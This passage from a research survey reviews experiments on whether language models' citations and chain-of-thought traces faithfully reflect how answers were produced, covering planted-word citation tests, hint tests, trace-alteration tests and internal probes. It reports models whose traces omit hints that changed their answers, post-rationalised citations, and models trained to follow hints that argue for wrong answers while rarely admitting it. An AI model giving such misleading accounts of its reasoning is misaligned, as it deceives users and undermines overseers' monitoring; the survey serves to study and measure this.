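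A citation that doesn't change is weak evidence of faithfulness either way. Suppose a model recalls that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for the passage that best supports this. It will cite the passage that states the fact, and planting "Berlin" in a passage about nightlife may not change its choice. The citation would pass the test but still be a post-rationalization. The planting rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of citations that are unfaithful.

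Some moved citations may be reasonable. Khan and Bhuyan told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, passage 4 did contain the words of the answer. That passage already mentioned the Joker, so adding "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end brought it fairly close to stating the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but did not check by hand how often it applies. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, where a model may attend to them more.

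The layout of a passage can affect citations too. In a test of agentic search, *CITECHOICE* (2026) turned the prose of 113 documents into bulleted lists without adding, removing or reordering a word. This raised the documents' share of citation credit by 6.7 percentage points. The model may really have relied on the documents more, perhaps because lists are easier to use. But the documents contained the same evidence as before, so citation counts are a poor measure of how much evidence a source provides.

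### Whether search training improves citations

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen2.5-7B model with reinforcement learning. The agents' training rewards depend mainly on whether the final answer is correct, and none checks citations. The table gives the attributable rate, in per cent, for words planted in uncited retrieved passages.

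| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was significantly better than the original model. R-Search was worse on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. That difference was no longer significant when the researchers planted the words in passages from other questions.

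The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. On Natural Questions, a fall of that size would have halved the rate, so the results make a large improvement unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. The 95% confidence interval for Search-R1 on that dataset runs from 6.9 points better than the original model to 4.2 points worse.

Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages. This makes the comparison fair but removes the searching that the agents were trained to do. An agent that chooses its own queries might keep better track of where each fact came from. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The models' rates therefore come from somewhat different sets of questions.

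The prompt also told the models to write only sentences with citations, which left no room for a reasoning trace, so the study provides no evidence on whether reasoning before an answer improves citations. It is good evidence that training on correct answers does not automatically improve them.

### When the answer came from memory

Abbas and colleagues designed a substitution test that checks the source of the answer more directly. They ran it, mostly with dates, on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, none of which has a thinking mode. In the table, a fact counts as coming from memory if the model still gave the original value.

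| Model | Facts from memory (%) | Memory facts with a citation (%) | Passage facts with a citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

Most of the facts came from the passages, even when the model could have recalled them. In 220 cases, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages. In 191 of these, it still gave the false value from the edited passages. So a model's ability to recall an answer is weak evidence that it answered from memory.

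The models that cited consistently did so about equally often whether a fact came from memory or from a passage, so a reader can't tell from the presence of a citation which source the model used. In the test, every citation for a remembered fact pointed to a passage that no longer contained that fact. In ordinary use, the passage would usually match the model's memory, so the citation would look correct.

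For Qwen2.5-7B, moving a date by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6%, and moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. The small edits probably reflect normal use better.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, Qwen2.5-14B also gave both the value from the passage and the one from its memory, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models rarely did this. Abbas and colleagues counted these as answers from the passage. Without them, the share of facts from memory would be 56 out of 280, or 20%, instead of 13.3%. Such an answer is arguably the best of all, since the user learns both the source's value and that it may be wrong.

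The results suggest that larger models rely more on memory, but the trend comes mostly from the smallest and largest Qwen models. The 14B model's rate is well above the rates of the two smallest models but not clearly above the 7B model's. The difference between model families is at least as large, since Llama's rate is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

The substitution test also changes every passage that contains the value, so it can show that an answer came from the retrieved text but not that it came from the cited passage. When several passages state the same fact, the model may have taken the answer from one and cited another.

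A retrieval system can't run this test on every answer, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a quicker signal. The best one compared the model's prediction for the disputed value with and without the passages. It scored between 0.70 and 0.88 at identifying facts that came from memory, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Such facts were rare, and at most 45% of the flags were right, so the signal was not accurate enough to be a useful warning. It mainly shows whether the model had memorized the value, but a model can still take a memorized value from the passage.

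### How a model decides to cite

Activation patching tests which parts of a model's internal activity cause a particular output. Researchers run the model on two similar inputs that lead to different outputs. They then copy the activity at one point from one run into the other and see whether the output changes.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss used this method on Llama-3.1-8B, another small model without a thinking mode. In their example, the model has to name the capital of Uganda. One version of the prompt contains the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other contains an irrelevant sentence with the same structure. The model is instructed to cite the document if it uses it and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

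After the model writes the answer, it either opens a citation bracket or ends the sentence. Van Dort and Heuss measured its preference D as the model's score for the bracket minus its score for a full stop. They then rated each patch with

score = (D_patched − D_irrelevant) / (D_relevant − D_irrelevant).

When activity from the run with the relevant document is patched into the run without it, a score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it made the model as inclined to cite as if it had received the document.

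One of the strongest effects came from the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both versions, but the internal activity at that word differs because only one of the documents mentions Uganda. Copying this activity from one version to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The model apparently marks that the question's subject also appears in the document, and later layers use that mark to determine whether the model gives a citation.

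Van Dort and Heuss expected the model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", to be central to this decision. It had some influence but was not among the strongest factors. They suggest that the model may choose its citations through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. This fits the Heath Ledger case, where four words containing the actor's name changed the citation but not the answer.

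The mechanism they found is spread over many components. Disrupting one attention head in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single head could restore much of it. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% made the model add over 90% of the citations it had missed. Weakening a stricter selection of components removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

These experiments show that the components affect whether the model cites. They don't show that the answer came from memory, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced it. Their irrelevant documents also contained neither the subject of the question nor the answer. If the model cited a document such as "Uganda is in East Africa", which matches the subject but does not support the answer, that would be much stronger evidence that matching names matters more than support.

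The main experiments used one document at a time, and the model did very badly with several documents. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, it cited exactly the right documents 0.1% of the time. Strengthening the same components raised this only to 2.4%.

*Context or Knowledge* (2026) examined a related behaviour, in which models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, report whether an answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. In one test, the document stated that the capital of France is Tokyo, and the model answered "Tokyo" and reported that this came from the document. Swapping in the internal record of a different document never changed the report, but swapping the internal record of the question often did, even though the document and answer stayed the same. This agrees with the Uganda result, where the deciding information was also stored with the question and not with the document.

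### Removing one passage at a time

In one example from the deletion test in *ProvenAI*, also called a leave-one-out test, the influence of the passages did not match the citations. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence.

The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing one of the two cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. Because a change in the citations alone counted as influence, the seven uncited documents may not have affected the answer. The result also comes from only one example.

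In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether a model can identify the document that most influences its answer. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model without a thinking mode, received 200 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with documents on both sides. It had to name the document whose removal would change its answer most. Naphade then removed each document and measured how much the model's probability of answering "yes" changed.

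The model named the right document for 26% of the questions. A random guess would be right about 11% of the time, since the full dataset has an average of 9.21 documents per question.

Part of this failure may come from the test. Naphade reports that all nine documents together moved Llama's probability of "yes" by an average of only 0.0074, although they changed 12.1% of its answers. If the documents often have so little combined effect, the differences between their individual effects may be tiny, and chance may largely determine which one counts as "most influential". The test would be more informative if it covered only questions where one document clearly mattered.

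Redundant passages are another problem for leave-one-out tests. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) studied 51 HotpotQA questions for which the system had retrieved at least two supporting passages. They scored Qwen3-8B's answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer. Removing one supporting passage lowered the score by about 0.2 on average, and removing two lowered it by 0.49.

For seven of the 51 questions, removing either passage alone left the answer correct, but removing both made it wrong. One of these questions was about a book series, and the two passages were about *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. The model named the right series when it had either passage, but a different one when it had neither. A leave-one-out test would have shown no effect from either passage.

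This helps explain why leave-one-out scores did poorly in the study by Abbas and colleagues, where they reached only 0.54 to 0.67 when used to tell whether a fact came from memory or from the passages.

### What happens when a used passage changes

For each question, Jain and Vedam also removed one passage, replaced it with one that did not support the answer, or added a second copy of it. Where possible, they chose a passage that the model reported using and that the benchmark lists as evidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on HotpotQA.

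| Change | Qwen3-8B (200 questions) | GPT-5.2 (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 69.0 |
| Passage removed | 28.5 | 48.0 |
| Passage replaced | 27.0 | 49.0 |
| Passage duplicated | 58.5 | 67.0 |

The results suggest that cited passages often did help produce the answer. Qwen3-8B lost about half its correct answers when a single passage was removed, usually one it had reported using. It got 22% right in a separate run without any passages, so removing that one passage reduced its accuracy almost as much as removing all five. GPT-5.2 lost a smaller share of its correct answers, possibly because it could recall more of them or work them out from the other passages.

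Duplicating a passage hardly affected accuracy, but it changed the models' stated confidence and which passages they listed as used. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly answered a question comparing the musical acts Badly Drawn Boy and Wolf Alice both before and after one passage was duplicated, but its stated confidence fell from 90% to 50%. The copy contained no new evidence, so the list of passages a model gives as used depends partly on how the input is arranged.

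The averages don't show whether any particular citation was faithful. Removing a passage also shortens the prompt and changes what surrounds the other passages, and both changes can affect the answer. Jain and Vedam describe their results as sensitivity to changes in the evidence, and don't claim to show how the models used that evidence internally. They also did not compare the models with thinking on and off.

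### Tests on current reasoning models

Most of the evidence on citations so far comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and no thinking mode. The main exceptions are Command R+ and Llama-3.1-70B, which are larger but also lack a thinking mode, and the two models in *CUE-R*. The closest test on newer models is *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 11 leading models, including GPT-5.5. However, most of the outside information in that test was a user's suggested answer, not a retrieved passage.

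Each model had to end its response with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none". The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. The suggestion counted as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. It counted as not influential if the model gave that answer in at least three repeats, or had not given it originally.

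This is a stricter standard than Wallat and colleagues' definition of citation faithfulness. It requires a model to report "none" if it reads "Berlin" in a document but would have answered "Berlin" anyway. The standard helps users see whether the source added anything, but it would forbid many citations that readers would consider honest.

The 11 models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on balanced accuracy, where 0.50 is chance. Nine of them named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of those that had made no difference, so its statements were almost uninformative. GPT-5.5 did better, naming 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

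Zhou and colleagues also tested retrieved passages, though only on smaller open models. Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, answered science questions presented alongside passages that argued for a wrong answer. Its statements about whether it had relied on the passage scored 0.66. The most common problem was that it credited a passage that had made no difference, the opposite of the problem with user suggestions. This resembles post-rationalization, and it occurred in a model that reasoned before it answered.

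Training can at least partly fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own responses, after correcting the final line to match the removal test's result. This raised its score on user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86, and its score on the science passages to between 0.77 and 0.84. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning trace, the trace scored 0.74, but the final line that users read stayed at 0.50.

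None of these experiments isolates the effect of reasoning on citations. The substitution test could do this if it were run on the same model and passages with thinking on and off. If reasoning helps, fewer cited facts should come from memory when thinking is on. The test should also change one passage at a time, to check whether the answer depends on the cited passage and not just on the retrieved text as a whole.

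## Does the written reasoning reflect the computation behind the answer?

A reasoning trace gives only a partial account of how a model reached its answer. When researchers plant a hint that changes a reasoning model's answer, the model mentions the hint in its trace between about 25% and 90% of the time on average, depending on the model, the kinds of hint and the method of counting. Models without reasoning training mention hints much less often. A trace also tends to affect the answer more when the model can't easily do the task without it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from quiz questions without retrieved passages, so much of its relevance to RAG is inferred.

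Many researchers nonetheless treat reasoning traces as a way to interpret the model. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used traces did so. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

### Planting a hint

The hint test checks whether a trace mentions something that demonstrably changed the answer. Chua and Evans (2025) give an example in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*. A model was asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash, and it correctly answered "Mississippian". When the researchers added a line saying that a Stanford professor thought the answer was B, the model switched to B ("Hohokam").

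In some traces, the model explained the switch. In one, it wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it asserted that the Hohokam were the temple-mound builders and never mentioned the professor. A reader of that second trace would think the model had relied on a fact about archaeology.

Only questions on which the answer switches to the hinted option count. If S answers switch and M of their traces credit the hint, then

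mention rate = M / S.

Some answers would have switched anyway, because models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt and don't always repeat themselves. Chua and Evans found that this happened on about 1% to 5% of questions, while their hints usually switched 10% to 30% of answers. If R is the number of switches to the hinted option that one would expect by chance, and those traces never credit the hint, a simple correction is

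corrected rate = M / (S − R).

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, a hint moves 200 answers to the hinted option, and the model credits the hint in 80 of those traces, a raw rate of 40%. If 3% of answers change at random and spread evenly over the other three options, about ten land on the hinted one by chance. Excluding those ten raises the rate to 80/190, or 42%. With a weaker hint that moves only 100 answers, 40 credited traces and 5% random switching, the same correction raises the rate from 40% to 48%. These corrections are too small to explain why many models mention hints in only a small minority of cases.

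Researchers can also design the test to reduce chance switching. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and every hint points to a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

The hint test leaves out every question on which the model keeps its original answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* includes these questions, which were 67% to 76% of its cases, and marks a model down if its trace doesn't mention the hint. This seems too strict as a test of process faithfulness, since a hint that had no effect is not part of how the model reached its answer. But someone who wants to know what the model detected in the prompt might still want the hint mentioned.

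### Results from 2023 to 2026

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, before reasoning models existed. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar sets of questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as a suggested answer. The feature changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it. On 13 hard reasoning tasks, biasing features lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%.

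In April 2025, Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Across all six, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. One kind of hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, together with the answer. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time and R1 19%. The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than the ones that mentioned it.

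Anthropic also trained models in an environment that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most versions of the test they acknowledged doing so in their traces less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often used the trace to argue for the wrong answer.

These rates, though low, are higher than those of ordinary models. Chua and Evans had three reasoning models and several ordinary ones write out their reasoning on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The table shows the percentage of switched answers for which a model's written reasoning included the hint as a reason for the switch.

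| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside one option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| A wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1, cited the professor only 7% of the time. The two models differ in training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a longer trace, but the gap is large and appears in all three families. When the hint was a user reply of "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no trace from any model gave it as the reason for changing the answer.

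Newer open models mostly mention hints in their reasoning more often than the two models Anthropic tested. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with Anthropic's six kinds of hint, using 300 MMLU questions and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Average mention rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Of the six kinds of hint, those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer had the lowest mention rate, at 35.5%.

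The exact figures depend heavily on the method used to decide what counts as a mention. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The rise from 25% to 89.9% therefore can't be taken as a measure of progress, but R1 did well enough with both Anthropic's and Chua and Evans's methods to suggest that the difference between it and older chat models is real.

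### What the trace mentions and the answer leaves out

Many products show users the answer but not the reasoning trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) therefore checked the answer and the trace separately in 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
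| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest mention rate in *Lie to Me*, mentioned the hint in its trace but not in its answer in 92.5% of these responses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never mentioned it in its 819 answers. A model's trace can therefore be informative even when its answer gives the user no warning.

The 11.8% probably understates how many traces failed to report the influence, because this study identified reports by searching for keywords. The keywords included "source" for one hint and "pattern" and "sequence" for another, and a trace can easily use these words without crediting the hint. A trace that mentions the professor but presents the answer as independently derived would also count as reporting the influence. On the other hand, the study included every response that matched the hint's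 wrong answer, and the model would have given some of those anyway.

### Altering the trace

An alteration test changes the trace and then checks the answer, unlike the hint test, which changes the question and then checks the trace. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic developed the main versions in 2023. They cut traces short, paraphrased them, inserted mistakes into them, or replaced them with meaningless filler.

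In a trace for the *Inception* question, for example, a researcher could delete the sentence about Nolan's birthplace, change his name to "Spielberg", or rephrase the whole trace. If rephrasing the trace without changing its meaning changes the answer, the answer depended on something other than what the words mean to a reader.

The score is the share of answers that change:

dependence = P(answer with altered trace ≠ original answer).

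Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of the written reasoning on the answer varied by task. Adding the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of their eight tasks, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), reasoning models that could use only the first half of their reasoning trace still got about 75% of the originally correct answers right. With the first three-quarters of the trace, they got over 90% of them right. This could mean that the models never needed the trace, or that they finished the useful work early and spent the rest on checking. Testing the models without a trace helps to separate these explanations. If accuracy is low without a trace and high with half of it, the first half helped the models reach the answer.

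Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered only one step of the trace, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue from there. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model without reasoning training.

| Questions | Normal accuracy (%) | Wrong answers after one altered step (%) |
|---|---|---|
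| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

Only the maths problems had changed numbers, so Jia and Mu also changed numbers in a difficult arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, and 64.5% of the answers were wrong. Changing the wording of the maths traces instead of the numbers misled the model only 6.5% of the time. Difficulty mattered more than the type of change.

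However, their conclusion that the model "ignores its own reasoning" on easy tasks is too strong. After the altered step, the model still had the question and the earlier correct steps, and it could write new ones. It might have used its trace and still have noticed the wrong number. The researchers tried to separate silent recovery from explicit correction, but the share of recoveries counted as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the judge's instructions. The experiment does establish how often a wrong step changes the answer.

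### Whether an omitted hint makes a trace unfaithful

Both tests are meant to measure process faithfulness, but they often give different results for the same trace. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of internal operations, and any description in ordinary language must omit most of them.

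Researchers gave hints to three small chat models. Under the hint test, at least 80% of the relevant traces counted as unfaithful because they never mentioned the hint. Replacing each of those traces with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% for one combination of model and hint. A trace can therefore influence the answer even if it never mentions the hint. The hint may affect the answer by changing what the model writes in the trace.

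This is a good reason to ask separately whether the model uses its trace and whether the trace includes what mattered, since "faithful" can refer to either. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly distinguishes necessity, meaning that the model uses the trace, from completeness, and adds a third property, sufficiency. It points out that a trace can be necessary and still omit information that mattered. The trace about the Hohokam may well be an example. If the model had to write "Hohokam culture is associated with the temple-mound builders" before it could choose B, the sentence did affect the answer, but it would still mislead the reader about why the model wrote it.

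Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. If n sampled traces follow the hint and c of them mention it, this chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For one model and the professor hint, it came close to 0.9 with 16 traces. They take this as a sign that the omissions come from limited space. But a trace that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would produce the same figure, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. Users normally read one trace, not 16. For the black squares and for hints hidden in metadata, even many more traces rarely produced a mention.

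### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Hint tests are artificial, since real users rarely include a wrong answer in a question. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for inaccurate reasoning traces without planting hints. They asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions that reversed the order of two items, so that exactly one answer in each pair had to be yes.

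In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, reasoning that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere. The same reasoning should have led it to answer yes when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Instead, it answered no, arguing that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of one another. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. Each trace sounds plausible alone, but the pair suggests that a tendency to answer no influenced the argument.

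Across 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of such contradictions, at 13.49%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows the most useful comparison because it can run with or without extended thinking. Its rate was 1.84% without thinking and 0.04%, or two pairs, with a small thinking budget. A much larger budget raised the rate slightly. On some questions, the model declined to answer for lack of information when it had the small budget, but invented reasons for an answer when it had the large one.

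The test finds only one kind of unfaithful trace, so a result of 0.04% doesn't mean the other 99.96% of traces are accurate. A pair counts only if the model is much more accurate on one version than on the other and its errors fit a general leaning towards yes or no. A model that always answers correctly will pass however it writes its traces. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that the answers may differ because reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls. In that case the trace could report those facts accurately, and the error would come from the model's recall.

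### Traces that continue after the answer is settled

A trace can also mislead by presenting a question as open when the model has already settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b by trying to identify the final answer at many points in each trace. They used a probe to predict it from the model's internal activity, made the model choose an option immediately (a forced answer), and had another language model (a monitor) read the trace so far and report whether it had reached an answer.

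On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, long before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace, with 0 meaning they rose together. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so its traces lagged behind its internal state on hard questions too.

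Stopping a trace as soon as the probe was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Most of the text on the easier questions therefore did little to improve the answer. "Theater" may still be too harsh a word, because it can be sensible to check an answer one already has. Such a check is misleading only if it reads as though the answer had not yet been found.

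Some expressions of doubt also reflected internal changes. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large change in the expected answer. Within those responses, however, the researchers found no consistent match between when the doubt appeared and when the internal change occurred.

It is hard to tell from the text which steps affected the answer. In an example from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), a model working on a geometry problem twice suspected a mistake, in two sentences that look equally important. It first wondered about the problem setup, and nothing changed. It then questioned the coordinates of a point and found a wrong sign, which raised its chance of reaching its eventual answer from about 52% to 94%.

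Du and colleagues measured this by restarting the model 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. The importance, or advantage, of step a after the text s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V is the share of restarts before the step that end in the model's original answer, and Q is the share after it. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the share by more than 0.1. Only 1.8% of the steps met this standard for Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, and fewer did with thinking on.

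Language models that judged the steps from their text did better than chance but far worse than the data allowed. Judges trained for the task found many of the steps that led to wrong answers, but recovered only 10% to 20% of what was possible for steps that led to correct ones. A plausible reading of a trace is therefore a poor guide to which part of it produced a correct answer. However, a step with no measured advantage can still be logically necessary. If a model works out part of a calculation every time, restarting it before that part makes no difference, even though the answer depends on it.

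### Reading the internal states

Since the text alone reveals so little, some researchers compare it with the model's internal activity. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that translates this activity into words. For each layer, the method estimates how a small change in the internal state would affect what the model writes later, and lists the words that the state makes more likely. These lists roughly describe the internal activity during each part of a reasoning trace.

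They then take pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and find the words that best separate them. A simple classifier labels new traces based on these words and how they change across layers and through the trace. In the faithful traces, the internal words stayed close to the content of the question, and words about checking became more common towards the end. In the unfaithful traces, words about explaining and reporting soon dominated.

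Averaged over five datasets, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.749 on Qwen3 and 0.737 on Llama 3.1, where 0.5 is chance. The best alternative for each model scored 0.655 and 0.644, and an LLM judge that could read only the trace scored lower. The classifier is clearly better than reading the text, but it still misjudges about a quarter of traces. It also needs access to the model's internals, and if its training labels reflect a narrow idea of faithfulness, it will learn that idea.

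### Whether traces are more accurate when the model needs them

In 2025, Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Scott Emmons and colleagues both responded to the pessimistic results. According to Du and colleagues' summary, they argued that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so the hint may not appear in its trace. But if it has to work through a long calculation, it must write the intermediate results in the trace, where a reader can see them.

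The argument is consistent with the limit on how many steps a model can take within its layers, which Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) also describe in *Opening the Black Box*. The experiments above mostly support it. Altered steps misled Gemma more often on harder tasks, and R1's traces kept pace with its internal state on GPQA but not on MMLU. Du and colleagues found fewer consequential steps on grade-school maths than on competition problems, where nearly every trace had at least one.

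Anthropic's results seem to contradict this, because Claude and R1 mentioned hints less often on harder questions. But a hint makes even a very hard question easy, since the model only has to copy the suggested option. Du and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they gave a small reasoning model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint about the verdict. Without the hint, 58% of the traces contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with it. So what matters is how hard it is to reach the given answer by the route the model actually takes, rather than how hard the question is. Anthropic similarly noted that the tasks in its own tests were not difficult enough to require a trace.

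The type of task is not a reliable guide to whether a model needs its written reasoning. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), individual steps mattered for 39% of Kimi-K2.5's answers when it sorted news articles by topic, but for only 1% of its answers to maths problems. MiniMax-M2.5 used its steps in 37% of cases when it judged whether a text was positive or negative. Most people would expect maths to need the steps more. Pan and colleagues also describe shortcuts in multi-hop questions, where a model links the subject directly to the final answer and skips the fact in between.

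If a model can't reach an answer without writing out the steps, those steps carry information about how it got there. But they may omit influences that the model doesn't need to write out. For example, a trace could contain every line of a calculation the model used and still leave out that the model chose that calculation because of a user's remark.

### What follows for answers based on passages

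Few researchers have run these tests with a retrieved passage as the hint. The closest case to a persuasive passage in the hint studies is the long argument for one option that Chua and Evans inserted. R1's traces mentioned the argument's influence 34% of the time, compared with 59% for the professor's opinion. This suggests that a trace can also leave out a retrieved passage that changed the answer.

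The inference is uncertain, though, because a RAG prompt tells the model to use the passages, whereas the model isn't supposed to use a quiz hint. It therefore has good reason to mention the passages in its trace, and may be more likely to credit one that made no difference to its answer. This was the most common error when Qwen3-8B reported on science passages in *Did the Model Use That?*. An ordinary hint test would miss it because the test counts only answers that switch.

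A hint test for RAG would have to include both cases. A researcher might change the passage about Germany's capital to name Bonn, and the trace might contain no mention of the conflict.

| Answer after the change | Trace credits the passage | Trace does not credit the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to Bonn | Accurate | Leaves out the passage's influence |
| Stays Berlin | Credits a passage the model did not follow | Probably accurate |

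Arcuschin and colleagues' reversed questions would also be easy to adapt to retrieval. Researchers could give a model two leases and ask whether the first has the longer notice period, then whether the second does. Because the leases state both notice periods, contradictory answers would be much less likely to come from differences in what the model recalls.

Alteration tests are somewhat closer to RAG. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) uses shortened traces on a limited sample to assess how much reasoning over retrieved documents contributes to the answer. Jia and Mu regard their altered step as a stand-in for several kinds of outside content that can enter a trace, including text from a retrieved document. If they are right, a false passage quoted halfway through a trace should mislead a model more often on hard questions than on easy ones. They did not test this with real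 passages.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. A model is given a finished reasoning trace and verified, up-to-date evidence that conflicts with it, and must answer without reasoning further. The researchers measure how often the model follows the evidence, and they remove the trace to measure how much its answers depend on it. Across different set-ups for the answering step, dependence on the trace did not indicate how often the model followed the evidence. So even if an alteration test shows that a system's answers come from its trace, one still can't tell whether the system would follow a corrected passage. This fits the counting experiments, in which models answered from their own lists even after researchers had erased the original records.

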